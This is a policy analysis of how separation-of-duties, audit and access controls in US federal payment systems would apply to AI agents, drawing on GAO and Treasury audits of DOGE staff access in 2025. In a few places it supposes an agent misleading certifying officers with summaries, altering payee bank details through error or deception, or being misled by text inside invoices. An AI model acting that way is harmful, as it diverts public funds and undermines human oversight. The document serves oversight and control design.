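# Separation of Duties and Audit Controls for AI Agents in Government Financial Systems

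## How public money is paid and where an AI agent could enter

Separation of duties, or segregation of duties, divides a task so that no single person or program can both carry out and conceal a wrongful transaction. In a government payment office, one employee typically prepares a payment, a second approves it, and another office sends the money and keeps the accounts. Audit controls include access logs, which record who did what to which data, and reconciliation, the comparison of two independently kept records of the same transactions. Governments designed these safeguards for human staff, but agencies have begun to use AI agents, which are programs built on a language model that choose and carry out steps themselves by calling tools such as databases or payment software. Some of the agents' work is closely related to the records that payments depend on.

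Most of the published evidence comes from the United States, where audit reports are public. The best documented cases of improper access involve people, not AI agents. In fiscal year 2025, the US Treasury's Bureau of the Fiscal Service made nearly 1.3 billion payments, totaling over $6 trillion, for more than 250 federal entities. These figures come from the Treasury Office of Inspector General's *Fiscal Service's Sensitive Payment Systems' Controls are Generally Adequate* (2026) and cover more than 88 percent of all federal payments.

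### The path of a payment

Suppose a company delivers equipment to a federal agency and sends its bill. The bill may well arrive through Treasury's Invoice Processing Platform, which handled 1.02 million invoices worth $122.4 billion in fiscal 2025, according to the Bureau of the Fiscal Service's capital investment plan for 2027. After agency staff approve the invoice, a data entry operator at the agency creates a payment schedule in the Secure Payment System (SPS). A payment schedule is a group of payments of one type that the agency submits, certifies and has paid together. A certifying officer then examines the schedule and certifies that the payments are legal, proper and correct, taking on legal responsibility for them.

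The Bureau of the Fiscal Service's scheduling rules allow the operator to be a government employee or a contractor, but the certifying officer must be a government employee. One person cannot hold both roles. Operators and certifying officers must pass an exam, hold a personal cryptographic credential and renew their designation every year.

Operators enter small and same-day payments directly. For large runs, the agency sends a bulk file to the Payment Automation Manager (PAM), Treasury's system for domestic payments, and the certifying officer certifies a summary schedule in SPS. These files can be very long. The inspector general's auditors drew their sample from 56,030 PAM schedules covering about two months in late 2024 and early 2025. PAM handles more than a billion payments a year, so an average schedule holds roughly 3,000 payments, although monthly benefit runs presumably raise the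 average.

PAM checks that each schedule is in proper form, certified and correctly computed. It then sends payment files to the Federal Reserve, which moves the money, mostly by electronic transfer. Other Treasury systems then pass the details to the Central Accounting Reporting System, the government's central books. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, sets out this sequence in *Department of Government Efficiency* (2026). Payments abroad go through a separate system, ITS.gov, which the Fiscal Service runs jointly with the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City.

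Under the scheduling rules, agencies may not hold, cancel or intercept an electronic payment once PAM has received the request, because PAM processes it so soon afterward. In practice, certification is therefore the agency's last dependable chance to stop the payment.

Some payments go through other systems. Offices with their own disbursing authority skip SPS for international payments and submit schedules and certifications directly to ITS.gov, where a "creator" and a "verifier" divide the work. Grants are often paid through the Automated Standard Application for Payments. Federal certifying officers authorise an account in advance, and the recipient, such as a state or university, draws on it as needed. That system carries over $725 billion, about 13 percent of the Fiscal Service's payments by value.

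### Four levels of access

The harm an agent can do on this path depends first on what its account is allowed to do. The Treasury Office of Inspector General makes the usual distinction between read-only access, which lets a user see data, and read and write access, which also lets the user change, delete or add data. This division is too coarse for payments because "write" covers both typing a draft that somebody else will check and sending a wire. Four levels fit the payment path better.

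| Level of access | Place on the payment path | Harm it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Reading records | Invoices, taxpayer correspondence, payment databases, central accounts | Disclosure of private data; a misleading summary that sways a human decision |
| Drafting a payment | The data entry operator's work in SPS, or the agency software that builds a bulk file | A wrong payee, a wrong amount or a duplicate, if the certifying officer misses it |
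| Changing records | Payee and bank details before payment; payment databases; accounting codes afterwards | Diversion of a genuine payment; loss or falsification of evidence |
| Releasing money | Certification in SPS or ITS.gov; operation of PAM or ITS.gov | Loss of funds, often beyond recall |

Agencies grant read access more easily than any other level of access, but it is riskier than it looks. An agent that reads a case file usually summarizes it. If the employee who decides the case relies on the summary without opening the file, an omission by the agent can determine the outcome even though the agent changed nothing. An agent can also disclose what it reads if it has a channel to the outside, such as email, and many agents have one because it makes them useful.

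An AI agent could hardly serve as the data entry operator under the present rules, because the paying agency designates a specific individual, who signs a form and takes the exam, and the Fiscal Service verifies the form. An agent is more likely to enter earlier in the process, in the agency's own financial software, where it might match invoices to orders or assemble the bulk file. The certifying officer would then see a summary schedule covering thousands of payments, and one wrong bank account number would not change the total.

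The agency also cannot count on PAM to catch a bad draft. The inspector general's auditors checked payee details in 18 schedules and found that Treasury had paid 4 with clearly invalid taxpayer numbers, such as those containing letters or one digit repeated nine times. A wider query covering two months found more than 560,000 such payments worth about $23 billion, nearly all from the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). The auditors could not tell how many were improper, and some may have been legitimate payments with a placeholder in the number field. Still, a system that accepts 999-99-9999 will not catch a plausible number that belongs to the wrong person.

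An agent that changes records can do more damage than one that only drafts, because a second person may not review the change. For example, an agent that maintains vendor files might, through error or deception, replace a supplier's bank account number without creating any payment. When a real invoice arrives weeks later, the operator schedules it, the officer certifies it in good faith, and the money goes to the wrong account. Write access to a payment system's database is even more serious. SPS separates the operator from the certifying officer within the application, but an account that edits the database directly may not have to go through the application. Treasury mistakenly gave one employee that kind of access to the SPS database in 2025, though auditors found no sign of any changes.

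Agencies also correct their accounts after payment. If an agency submits a payment with an invalid accounting code, PAM may post it to a default account, and the agency then has until the third business day after the month closes to reclassify it. This work is repetitive and has a deadline, so it is an obvious candidate for an agent. However, the agent would need write access to the record that an auditor would later use to trace the payment.

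Treasury's current rules allow only a government employee to certify payment schedules, so an agent that certified them itself would break those rules. Permission to release payments should be separate from every other kind of write access because there is little time to stop a payment after release. The Bureau of the Fiscal Service now offers agencies instant payments through FedNow, the Federal Reserve's real-time network, which shortens that time further. With grants, the recipient starts each withdrawal, so the agent requesting federal money could belong to a university or a state government, and no federal agency would have chosen it or set its permissions.

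### What agencies have deployed

Federal payment offices used automation before AI agents existed. By 2024 the Fiscal Service was using more than 100 software bots, which it credited with saving 186,000 employee hours, according to Federal News Network's *For Fiscal Service, intelligent automation transforms federal workflows*. Treasury also offers agencies machine-learning tools that help them spot improper payments before the money goes out, as described in GovCIO Media's *Treasury Expands Data Analytics to Combat Fraud, Improper Payments*. Neither is an agent in the sense used here, because a conventional bot repeats steps that a programmer laid down and a screening model returns a flag or a score for someone else to act on.

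The IRS began using AI agents in November 2025, when it introduced Salesforce's Agentforce software in the Office of Chief Counsel, the Taxpayer Advocate's office and the Office of Appeals, according to the Axios article *IRS deploys AI agents*. The agents search files and summarise cases, which puts them at the reading level. Paul Tatum, a Salesforce executive, said that they may not make final decisions or pay out funds. This is a vendor's assurance, and it doesn't explain how the limit works. An agent whose account has no permission to pay is under much firmer control than one that is only instructed not to. The IRS workforce had by then fallen from 100,000 to about 75,000 in a year, so fewer staff were available to check the agents' summaries.

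Treasury's 2025 inventory of AI uses lists two more agentic tools at the IRS. Both were still in the "pre-deployment" stage when FedScoop's *IRS ramps up AI use amid staff cuts, Treasury inventory shows* appeared. The "IaaP Accelerator" would examine the code that configures the agency's cloud systems, flag security and compliance failures, and write explanations for employees to review. "Zero Paper AI Routing for Digitalization" would decide where to send scanned mail from taxpayers. The inventory does not describe either tool as involving payments, but routing goes a little beyond reading because the choice of queue determines who sees a document and how soon.

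The project nearest to a payment decision is a pilot that an IRS official, Jim Clifford, described on November 13, 2026. Existing machine-learning models flag tax returns with anomalies, and the IRS compares those returns with other data to judge the risk of identity theft or fraud. The agent would then read what the taxpayer sends back, summarise it, build the case and hand it to an employee who makes the decision, as Bracken (2026) reports in *IRS eyes agentic AI tool to help staffers process potential fraud cases*. Clifford gave no date for deployment. Here too the agent would formally only read and draft some case documents, but the employee's judgment may affect whether a taxpayer gets a refund, and the agent will have selected much of what that employee sees.

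Outside Treasury, the Technology Modernization Fund, which finances federal computer projects, announced two relevant investments at about the same time. Will (2026), in *New TMF investments*, reports $17.3 million for agents at the State Department, mainly for help-desk work, research and scenario planning, with a person reviewing every automated decision. Employees there will also be able to build their own agents. Another $52.3 million will go to the Agriculture Department's National Finance Center, which handles pay for hundreds of thousands of federal employees, to replace its payroll system with a platform "built around artificial intelligence and automation". The announcement does not specify whether the platform will include agents or what they could change, and those details will decide which of the four levels applies.

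None of these public documents shows an AI agent that has write access to a federal disbursement system or that drafts or certifies payment schedules. The entries for PAM's parent programme and ITS.gov in the Fiscal Service's capital investment plan cover cloud migration, payment validation and security repairs, and mention no agent. An agent could still be in use without appearing in any of these documents, because the inventories that should list it have large gaps.

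### Knowing which agents exist

An agency cannot limit the permissions of an agent it does not know about. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published in March, found quality problems in 62 entries on the IRS's internal list of AI uses, although the Treasury Department's *Treasury Compliance Plan* describes the department's AI inventory as "comprehensive and regularly audited". The IRS has the most AI uses of any Treasury bureau. Its list had 126 active uses in June 2025, up from 10 in August 2022. Over a quarter of the uses had no stated benefit, and nearly a tenth lacked a status or a stage of development, so a reader could not tell whether those tools were running.

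The inventory left out other uses entirely. One was the AI in ID.me, a contractor's service that verifies taxpayers' identities. IRS officials told GAO they had not known that the service used AI. The inventory also omitted several contracted tools that criminal investigators used to gather information online. A procurement official said the agency had not yet checked thousands of contracting documents for signs of AI. For payment systems, this gap matters most, because an agency can get an agent as a new feature in accounting software it already buys, without anyone deciding to acquire one.

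Delays and staff losses added to the inventory's problems. Work on a tool for spotting possible insider threats began in November 2022, but the tool did not appear in the inventory until June 2025. The team that maintained the inventory lost over three-quarters of its staff, and in early 2025 it suspended its quality reviews. GAO and the IRS also disagreed about what counts as one use. The IRS had built a model to select tax returns for research audits, and two other units had since begun using it to select returns for enforcement audits, but the inventory listed all these uses under a single entry. GAO thought each setting needed its own entry, while IRS officials considered it one tool with one goal. GAO's view seems safer for agents, because the same software can be harmless with read-only access in one office and dangerous with write access in another.

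The public sees even less, because the IRS had marked 65 of the 126 uses as too sensitive to publish or as exempt research. Agencies across the government reported 3,611 uses for 2025, more than double the previous year's total, according to ExecutiveGov's *Federal AI Use Cases Surge Past 3,600 as Agencies Scale Adoption*. But *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026), from the White House budget office (OMB), lets agencies report common commercial products in bulk and exempts the Defense Department, some of whose organisations pay through ITS.gov. The absence of a payment agent from these lists is therefore weak evidence that none exists.

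The IRS agreed to all eight of GAO's recommendations, and in February 2026 it issued a policy that specifies when its rules cover AI from outside suppliers. GAO also pointed out that the IRS already owned contract-management software that could search the full text of its contracts. Such a search would find suppliers' AI. To control an agent near payment records, the IRS would also have to record which accounts the agent uses and what each account can change.

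## The internal-control rules that apply

The head of a federal agency is responsible for the controls over its money, whether an employee, a contractor or software does the work. The Federal Managers' Financial Integrity Act of 1982, now in 31 U.S.C. § 3512, requires agency heads to establish controls that "reasonably ensure" that spending complies with the law, that assets are safe from waste, loss and misuse, and that the accounts record revenue and spending properly. Every year they must evaluate those controls and send the President and Congress a signed statement on whether the controls meet the Act's requirements. If the controls do not, the agency head must also report each material weakness and a schedule for correcting it.

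The Act requires an agency's controls to be "consistent with standards the Comptroller General prescribes". GAO, the congressional agency that the Comptroller General heads, writes those standards. OMB, a White House office, must consult the Comptroller General and then write the guidelines agencies follow to evaluate whether their controls meet the standards.

### The Green Book

The current standards are GAO's *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025), known as the Green Book, which took effect with fiscal year 2026. They have five components. The control environment covers ethics, organizational structure and accountability. Risk assessment means working out what could go wrong. Control activities are specific safeguards, such as approvals and limits on access. Information and communication means getting reliable information to the people who need it. Monitoring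 means checking that the other four components keep working.

The components contain 17 principles, and an agency must meet all of them except in rare circumstances. If an agency doesn't meet a principle, the component containing it fails, and the agency can't call its control system effective. GAO also gives guidance under each principle. Most of it is optional, but some of it requires agencies to keep particular documents.

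Principle 9, on significant changes, applies as soon as an agency considers using an agent. Since the 2025 revision, an agency must document how it identifies such changes and responds to the risks they bring. Giving an AI agent access to payment records would surely be a significant change. Principle 10 covers the design of control activities, including separation of duties. Principle 11 covers information technology. Under its guidance, managers limit each user to the functions that match the user's responsibilities.

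GAO divides controls into preventive ones, which stop an error before it happens, and detective ones, which find it afterwards. The Secure Payment System uses a preventive control when it stops one person from both entering and certifying a schedule. A monthly reconciliation that finds a duplicate payment is a detective control. Denying an AI agent permission to change bank details would be preventive, and reviewing any changes it made to them each week would be detective.

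GAO says agencies should consider preventive controls first because they are generally cheaper and work well against fraud and improper payments. The effectiveness of a detective control depends on how quickly the agency corrects the errors it finds. This is a serious limitation for federal payments because certification is usually an agency's last chance to stop one. If a reviewer finds an error after that, the agency may have to ask the recipient to return the money.

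GAO also distinguishes controls by their precision. A check on individual items is generally more precise than a check on a total. By that measure, certifying a summary schedule is a weak control over any single payment in it.

In a footnote, the Green Book requires managers to design controls over data sources and data processing where an agency relies on AI to "inform, influence, or execute decisions or actions". GAO evidently expected AI to carry out decisions as well as advise on them. But the footnote is about data, and an agent with good data can still do harm if its account has too much access. Agencies have to rely on the general guidance on access to address that risk.

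### The dispute over Circular A-123

OMB's guidelines are in Circular A-123, which OMB (2026) reissued on March 10 with immediate effect. In the covering letter, OMB's director, Russell Vought, wrote that earlier versions had "overly deferred" to outside bodies "whose views are not binding on the Executive Branch", and named GAO. Vought blamed this deference for "widespread abuse" of public money but gave no examples. OMB (2025) had already revised its main budget circular in August 2025 to describe GAO's opinions as non-binding.

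GAO did not accept this. A spokesperson told Nextgov/FCW (*Vought takes aim at GAO in new guidance*, 2026) that by law GAO and OMB establish internal controls for agencies "in consultation with each other". In December 2026, GAO's web page *The Green Book* still listed the standards as a requirement for executive agencies. The trade publication MeriTalk, by contrast, interpreted the new circular as reducing the Green Book to a reference point.

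The wording of the 1982 Act favors GAO on the central question, because it requires agencies' controls to follow the Comptroller General's standards. OMB's summary of the Act, in the circular's introduction, omits that clause. The spokesperson's version was also slightly inaccurate, because the Act requires OMB to consult GAO about the evaluation guidelines but doesn't require GAO to consult OMB about the standards.

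OMB's position is stronger on GAO's audit recommendations and legal opinions, which this Act does not make binding. OMB could also make a constitutional argument, although Vought's letter doesn't. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court held that Congress could not give the Comptroller General executive power, because Congress can remove that officer. The case was about automatic budget cuts, and the Court did not decide whether writing control standards is an executive power.

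The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, argues in *OMB's Latest Attempt to Sideline GAO* that agencies evaluate their own programs and will measure them inconsistently if each one uses its new freedom to set its own controls. POGO wants Congress to press OMB to withdraw the revision or, failing that, to use its power over funding to keep agencies on GAO's standards.

So far the practical change looks smaller than the letter suggests. The circular contains a table with the same five components and 17 principles as the Green Book, in closely matching wording, and Principle 10 is identical. OMB also still requires agencies to report each year on whether their accounting systems conform to standards that the Comptroller General prescribes under a neighboring section of the law. Cooperation has continued too. FASAB's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2026), the agreement among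 GAO, Treasury and OMB on how to set federal accounting standards, took its current form on April 1, three weeks after the letter.

The two documents differ more in the detail beneath the principles, and some of that detail matters for agents.

| Subject | Green Book | Circular A-123 |
|---|---|---|
| Separation of duties | Different people authorize, process and record, and review transactions, and handle the assets | Various "employees and units" share key tasks; the definition does not list the tasks |
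| A significant change, such as a new agent | The agency must document its process for assessing changes | OMB encourages agencies to have such a process |
| No workable preventive control | A rare situation; the agency strengthens and speeds up its detective controls | The agency strengthens its detective controls and monitoring |
| New technology | Guidance on developing and changing systems, with a footnote on AI | General questions about benefits, risks and the changes to controls that the technology makes necessary |

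The second row probably matters most. Suppose a supplier adds an agent to accounting software that an agency already uses. Under the Green Book, the agency should have a written process for assessing such a change. An agency that followed only the circular would still have to respond to significant changes, but it could more easily do so informally, leaving an auditor little to examine. Inspectors general can still audit against the Green Book, so an agency that ignored it would risk an adverse finding.

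The circular also determines who hears about a failure. Agencies keep ordinary and "significant" deficiencies inside the organization, although they should tell their inspector general. They report only material weaknesses to OMB and Congress, and the agency head largely decides whether a deficiency is that serious. If an agency found that an AI agent's account could edit payee records without authority and then removed the permission, Congress might never learn of it.

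Under OMB's rules, an agency that hires an outside organization to do part of its work remains responsible for the controls. It should review the supplier's controls and add its own where needed. The IRS therefore has to determine for itself what stops its Salesforce agents from paying out funds.

### Whether an agent can hold a separate duty

Under Circular A-123, separation of duties means dividing important work "among various employees and units of an organization". An AI agent isn't an employee, because federal personnel law defines an employee as an officer or individual appointed to the civil service, and a program is neither. It is harder to exclude agents from the term "unit". An agency could set up one unit of agents to draft payments and another to check them, and claim that two units had divided the work.

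The rest of the circular doesn't fit that reading. It says that people at every level carry out internal control, and under principle 5, managers hold individuals accountable for their control responsibilities. An agency can discipline or dismiss an employee who approves a fraudulent payment, but it can only correct an agent or switch it off. The Green Book more explicitly divides duties "among different people" so that no one individual controls every key part of a transaction.

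The word "employees" can't be completely literal, however, since Treasury already lets contractors serve as data entry operators. GAO and OMB also accept automated controls, which GAO considers generally more reliable than manual ones because they are less prone to human error. If a conventional program may block a payment that has no matching invoice, an agent should arguably be allowed to make the same check.

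An agent may perform a check, but the check should count as an automated control, not as a second person's judgment. GAO's confidence in automation also fits conventional software better than agents. A fixed rule gives the same result for the same invoice every time, while an agent may not, and text in the invoice can mislead the agent.

The sounder reading is that an agent is a tool and that a named employee answers for what it does. If one employee runs two agents, one to draft payments and one to approve them, the agency has not separated any duties. The second agent may catch some mistakes, but a dishonest employee could instruct both. An agent with its own account and no responsible employee is worse, because there is nobody whose duties the agency can separate. The agency should name a responsible employee before it gives an agent access.

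It isn't obvious who the named employee should be. One person may start the task, another may have written the agent's instructions, and an administrator may have set its permissions. GAO's guidance on information technology helps by suggesting that different people design, test and install a system, and that those who process transactions be separate from those who manage databases. For agents, this would mean that the employee who writes an agent's instructions should not be the only one to test it, and should not certify the payments it drafts.

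An agency can also comply with the wording of these rules and still lose much of their protection. Suppose a data entry operator uses an agent to prepare a schedule, and the certifying officer asks the same agent to summarize it. Two employees have taken part, as the circular requires, but one faulty agent could mislead them both. Neither document's definition of separation of duties requires the two people to use independent tools.

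GAO lets managers design alternative controls where separation of duties isn't practical "because of limited personnel or other factors". That exception makes sense for an office with three employees. But a large agency that has cut its finance staff might invoke it to let an AI agent handle several steps in a row, with an employee reviewing the results at the end of the month. Payments go out quickly, so such a review would be a poor substitute for having a second person check payments before release.

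### How a system's impact rating selects its controls

The Green Book and Circular A-123 set out what controls should achieve but leave most technical settings open. Agencies use Special Publication 800-53 for those settings. It is a catalog of security and privacy controls from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), with more than a thousand controls and enhancements, and no system needs all of them.

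An agency first rates how much harm would follow if the system's information leaked, if someone altered it, or if it became unavailable. Each rating is low (limited harm), moderate (serious harm) or high (severe or catastrophic harm), and the highest of the three becomes the rating for the whole system. That rating determines the baseline, a starting set of controls. The agency then tailors the baseline by adding controls, justifying any it removes, and filling in blanks such as how long an unused account may stay open. Finally, a senior official accepts the remaining risk and authorizes the system to operate.

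If disclosing a payment database would cause serious harm, and altering its records could send out billions of dollars wrongly, its integrity rating would be high, and so would its overall rating. AC-5, the control that requires separation of duties, is in the moderate and high baselines but not in the low one.

The rating applies to a single system, which creates a problem for agents because they work across several. An agency might use an agent to summarize public documents on a platform rated low, and later connect the same agent to its accounting software. The accounting software would keep its stricter controls, but the platform that runs the agent and holds its instructions would not have them unless the agency rated it again. It would be safer to rate the platform by the most harmful action that the agent's accounts allow on any system it can reach.

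NIST has been developing overlays, which adapt the catalog to one kind of technology. According to NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases*, an overlay can select controls, modify them for particular risks, add guidance and fill in values that the catalog leaves blank. In August 2025, NIST released a concept paper that proposed overlays for generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents working together, and AI developers (NIST, 2025).

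NIST has not yet published the agent overlays, and more than a year after the concept paper, agencies have no finished overlay to follow. In January 2026 NIST released an annotated outline for predictive AI, which forecasts or classifies. In October it changed the project's name from COSAiS to COSIS because a September executive order had directed agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". In early December the project's web page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, offered only the concept paper and the predictive outline. NIST has also circulated a paper on identities for agents.

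The general controls apply in the meantime. NIST considers them a common foundation for AI and expects agencies to use methods similar to those for other software. The difficulty will come from agents' ability, as NIST describes it, to make decisions and act "with limited human supervision". An agency using the catalog today has to decide for itself how much supervision to require for an agent that can change a payment record, and two agencies may well decide differently.

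### Additional requirements for high-impact AI

Agencies must also follow OMB's memoranda on AI, in addition to the financial and security rules. The main one is M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). OMB still listed it in July 2026, with no replacement. A later memorandum, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), covers the language models that agencies buy and advises agencies to check freely licensed models against M-25-21 before using them.

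M-25-21 excludes software that follows only rules written by people. It therefore would not cover most of the Fiscal Service's older bots, but it would cover an agent that replaced one of them. Its strict requirements apply only to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on certain interests. Those interests include civil rights, access to government programs and services, and the government's "strategic assets or resources". A use can be high-impact even if a person oversees the decision.

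Before deploying high-impact AI, an agency must test it under realistic conditions and write an impact assessment. Someone in the agency who didn't work on the system must review the assessment, and the official who accepts the risk must sign it. Once the system is running, the agency must monitor it, train its operators, and provide suitable human oversight. It must also take feedback from users and the public and, where appropriate, offer people affected by the system's decisions a human review and an appeal. The system must have a fail-safe where practicable. Agencies had until April 2026 to document all this, and they must stop any high-impact use that doesn't comply.

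These safeguards are substantial, but it is uncertain whether they apply to a payment agent. OMB presumes that some uses of AI are high-impact, including deciding eligibility for benefits and detecting fraud against government services, but processing payments isn't on its list. An agent that changes suppliers' bank details might still meet the general definition of high-impact, since it affects public funds. But an agency could argue that the certifying officer makes the decision and that the agent's draft is only one input. OMB accepts that AI can contribute to a high-impact process without being a principal basis for the outcome.

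Agencies have an incentive to read the definition narrowly, and the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) has already done so for hiring. OMB's list includes pre-employment screening, but OPM advised in August that AI that supports the evaluation of applicants probably falls outside the stricter category, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026). An agency could apply the same reasoning to an AI agent that "supports" a certifying officer.

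The IRS's planned agent for identity theft cases is more likely to qualify as high-impact, because it would help decide whether a tax return is fraudulent. However, OMB exempts pilots from the required practices if they are limited in scale and duration and the agency's chief AI officer certifies them. The agency must still apply the practices where practicable and, when possible, let the people affected choose whether to take part. That choice is hard to offer in a fraud check, because identity thieves would presumably opt out.

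Human oversight may be the hardest requirement to meet. In October 2026 an Agriculture Department technology official called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because of cuts (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). The same department runs the National Finance Center, whose new payroll platform will rely on AI. If an agency can't supply the oversight that a high-impact use needs, it must stop the use or obtain a waiver from its chief AI officer. One ground for a waiver is that the requirement would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations", which an understaffed agency could plausibly claim. The chief AI officer must justify the waiver in writing, report it to OMB within 30 days and renew it every year. The agency must also publish a summary, unless law or government policy prevents it.

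## What the recorded cases of improper access show

The most complete record of access controls failing around federal payments covers events at Treasury in early 2025, which auditors reconstructed almost day by day. Two other cases, at the Social Security Administration and the IRS, concern the copying of records, some of it proven or admitted and some only alleged. The users in all three cases were people, so any conclusions drawn from them about AI agents are inferences.

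### Two employees at Treasury

President Trump created the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) by executive order on January 20, 2025, with the stated aim of modernizing federal technology. The order directed agency heads to give DOGE's central office "full and prompt access" to all unclassified records and systems, and to set up their own DOGE teams. Treasury's team worked at the Bureau of the Fiscal Service to understand and improve the payment process, and to flag foreign aid payments for the State Department to review. In its April 2026 account of the team's access, GAO refers to the two team members involved as employee A and employee B.

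Employee B joined Treasury on January 21. Treasury rated the job "special-sensitive", its label for positions whose holders could do "inestimable damage" to national security. The next day, it granted B an interim secret clearance after a fingerprint check and a review of B's security questionnaire, but before the background investigation.

On January 30, payment data left the bureau by email. Employee A had asked a bureau employee for a spreadsheet of payments that USAID, the foreign aid agency, had made between January 22 and 24. The spreadsheet listed names and amounts for over 350 people, including USAID staff and private individuals. Employee A emailed the file to Employee B, who emailed it without approval to two DOGE team members at the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's property and purchasing agency. B had put a password on the file but included the password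 in the same email. Bureau staff discovered the email only after B had left, when they examined B's laptop.

On January 31 the bureau gave B access to PAM and SPS. B was supposed to be able to view, copy and print data but not change it, but an administrator mistakenly granted write access to SPS, which would have allowed B to change payment amounts. Staff corrected the error on February 1. B did not receive login credentials until February 5, when staff gave B a guided tour of the system, so the write access went unused. GAO found no evidence of changes to the data.

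On February 3, B gained read access to a third system, the government's central accounts. B could also read copies of the source code for three payment systems. Bureau officials then learned that B had never signed the bureau's security rules, and on February 6 they asked B to sign. B resigned that day, and the bureau removed B's access.

B got the data through two colleagues and sent the spreadsheet a day before getting direct access to any payment data, so stricter permissions in PAM or SPS would not have prevented the leak. The control on outgoing email was the last one that could have stopped it.

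Employee A never had an account in the payment systems. Bureau staff opened whichever system A asked about and showed A the data, which GAO calls "over the shoulder" access. Such viewing leaves no log tied to the viewer, and the bureau could not give GAO a full list of the systems A saw. As a result, the access record is less complete for the more senior of the two employees, who carried out the duties of Treasury's Fiscal Assistant Secretary and had requested the spreadsheet. Neither employee had responded to GAO's requests to talk when it published its report.

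At least one control worked as intended. B tried to connect a USB storage device to the bureau laptop, and the laptop blocked it. Connecting a device did not in itself break the rules, and GAO could not determine what B meant to do with it.

### How GAO scored the controls

GAO's auditors compared the tickets requesting access with the permissions they saw on the accounts. They also interviewed officials and read system logs, the bureau's examination of the laptop, and sworn statements from related lawsuits. They chose 15 controls from NIST's catalog that matter for users with broad access, then dropped one because nobody could establish whether B had worked away from the office.

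Of the remaining 14 controls, the bureau had fully implemented five, partly implemented seven and failed to implement one. The fourteenth did not apply because it concerned changes to the systems, and the DOGE team had made none. The bureau did best at keeping unauthorized software off its laptops, encrypting their hard drives, and collecting and reviewing logs. It did worst at controlling system access, where it had not fully implemented any of the five controls.

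GAO nevertheless rated that area "partially implemented", a grade that requires an agency to satisfy at least a third of the controls. The area grades make sense if GAO counted each partly implemented control as half satisfied. Those grades alone give a somewhat more favorable picture than the individual results support.

GAO made six recommendations, each of which matches something that went wrong with employee B.

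| What went wrong | Missing control | The bureau's reply to GAO |
|---|---|---|
| B's account had write access to SPS for about a day | A check that the access granted matches the access approved | Agreed |
| B emailed unencrypted payment data to another agency | Software that blocks such emails, or a review that includes emails to other agencies | Agreed |
| B used payment systems without completing security training | A rule requiring training before broad access; staff had applied a 60-day deadline | Agreed |
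| B never signed the security rules | A check for the signature; staff assumed that anyone with a bureau laptop had signed | Took no position; said Treasury had since fixed this, but GAO had seen no proof |
| B had access to payment data on an interim clearance | A minimum level of screening for broad access | Took no position; said Treasury's manual already covers screening |
| Nobody held an exit interview with B | A procedure for people who leave suddenly | Took no position; said its exit procedures do not cover Treasury employees |

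The score does not cover employee A because GAO tested the controls only for the person with direct access. GAO is still trying to establish what A saw.

An unclear request contributed to the write-access error. The requester amended the ticket several times, switching between "read-only" and "read/write", and the last entry before approval was "read/write". Treasury officials told GAO that this had confused the administrator, yet the access granted matched that last entry. GAO recommends comparing the access granted with the access approved, but that check might well have missed this error. It will work only if the approving official signs off on one clearly stated level of access.

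The bureau's data loss prevention software, which scans outgoing messages for sensitive information, didn't stop the email because staff had set it mainly to catch personal data going to recipients outside the federal government. They had done so because employees send large amounts of payment data to other agencies every day. The daily reports that staff reviewed had the same gap. Treasury's lawyers told GAO that reviewing every unencrypted email of this kind would be infeasible. That may be true of human review, but GAO also offered automatic blocking as an option.

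The bureau considered the leak "low risk" because the spreadsheet contained no Social Security numbers, addresses or birth dates. Officials couldn't document whether the bureau's privacy officer had agreed. The conversation took place by phone, and a privacy director has since retired.

### Why the inspector general's verdict was milder

The Treasury Office of Inspector General published an audit six weeks after GAO's and found the bureau's access controls "generally adequate". Its auditors examined the cases of 20 people who had gained or lost access to PAM, SPS or the international payment system between October 2024 and February 2025. The bureau had followed its procedures for all but one, a Treasury employee whose dates and circumstances match employee B's.

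The inspector general tested the bureau's ordinary process for granting and removing access against seven NIST controls, while GAO tested whether 14 controls had held for one person with unusually broad access. A process can work for almost everyone and still fail in the one case that an auditor has reason to examine closely.

The inspector general mentioned the write-access error but did not count it as a finding, because staff caught it within a day and the employee had not used the access. GAO did count it, because the bureau had no process that would reliably catch the next one. GAO's approach is more useful for judging a preventive control. The inspector general in effect credited the bureau for the four days between the correction and B's first login, a delay nobody had planned as a safeguard.

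The inspector general's auditors agreed that B should have encrypted the emailed file and obtained approval, but they were easier on B in one respect because they found the bureau's email policy contradictory. The policy required encryption for some "low-risk" personal data but not all, and did not clearly explain how to tell which data needed it. The auditors also noted that B had tried to protect the file by adding a password and changing its extension. GAO, by contrast, blamed the violation on the bureau's failure to put all the necessary controls in place.

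The inspector general also found that the bureau had no written procedure for changing a user's access to the PAM database, a weakness GAO did not report. An official said staff generally understood what to do. The bureau has since moved the database to a newer platform and says a written procedure now covers all its databases. The audit's other findings mainly concern payments.

Together, the audits suggest that the bureau's controls worked for people who went through the usual onboarding but failed for an employee who did not. Bureau officials gave the inspector general this explanation for why the employee got access before receiving the security rules. An agency's first AI agent would also fall outside the usual onboarding, which assumes a human employee. GAO's close study of one exception is therefore a better guide to the risks of agents than the inspector general's 19 good results.

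### What the bureau and Congress did next

The bureau's position on who had to follow its rules changed between the two audits. In its reply to GAO, it stressed that B worked for Treasury, not the bureau, and made this point about both the unsigned rules and the missing exit interview. GAO answered that the bureau's security procedures make no such distinction. By June, the bureau had told the inspector general that it would rewrite its policies to cover all users, whoever employs them, and to require each user to sign the rules or complete a training module on them before getting access. The bureau agreed with the goals of all nine of the inspector general's recommendations.

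In August 2026, GAO still listed all six of its recommendations as open, meaning it had not confirmed any corrective action. The bureau may have done more by then than it had documented.

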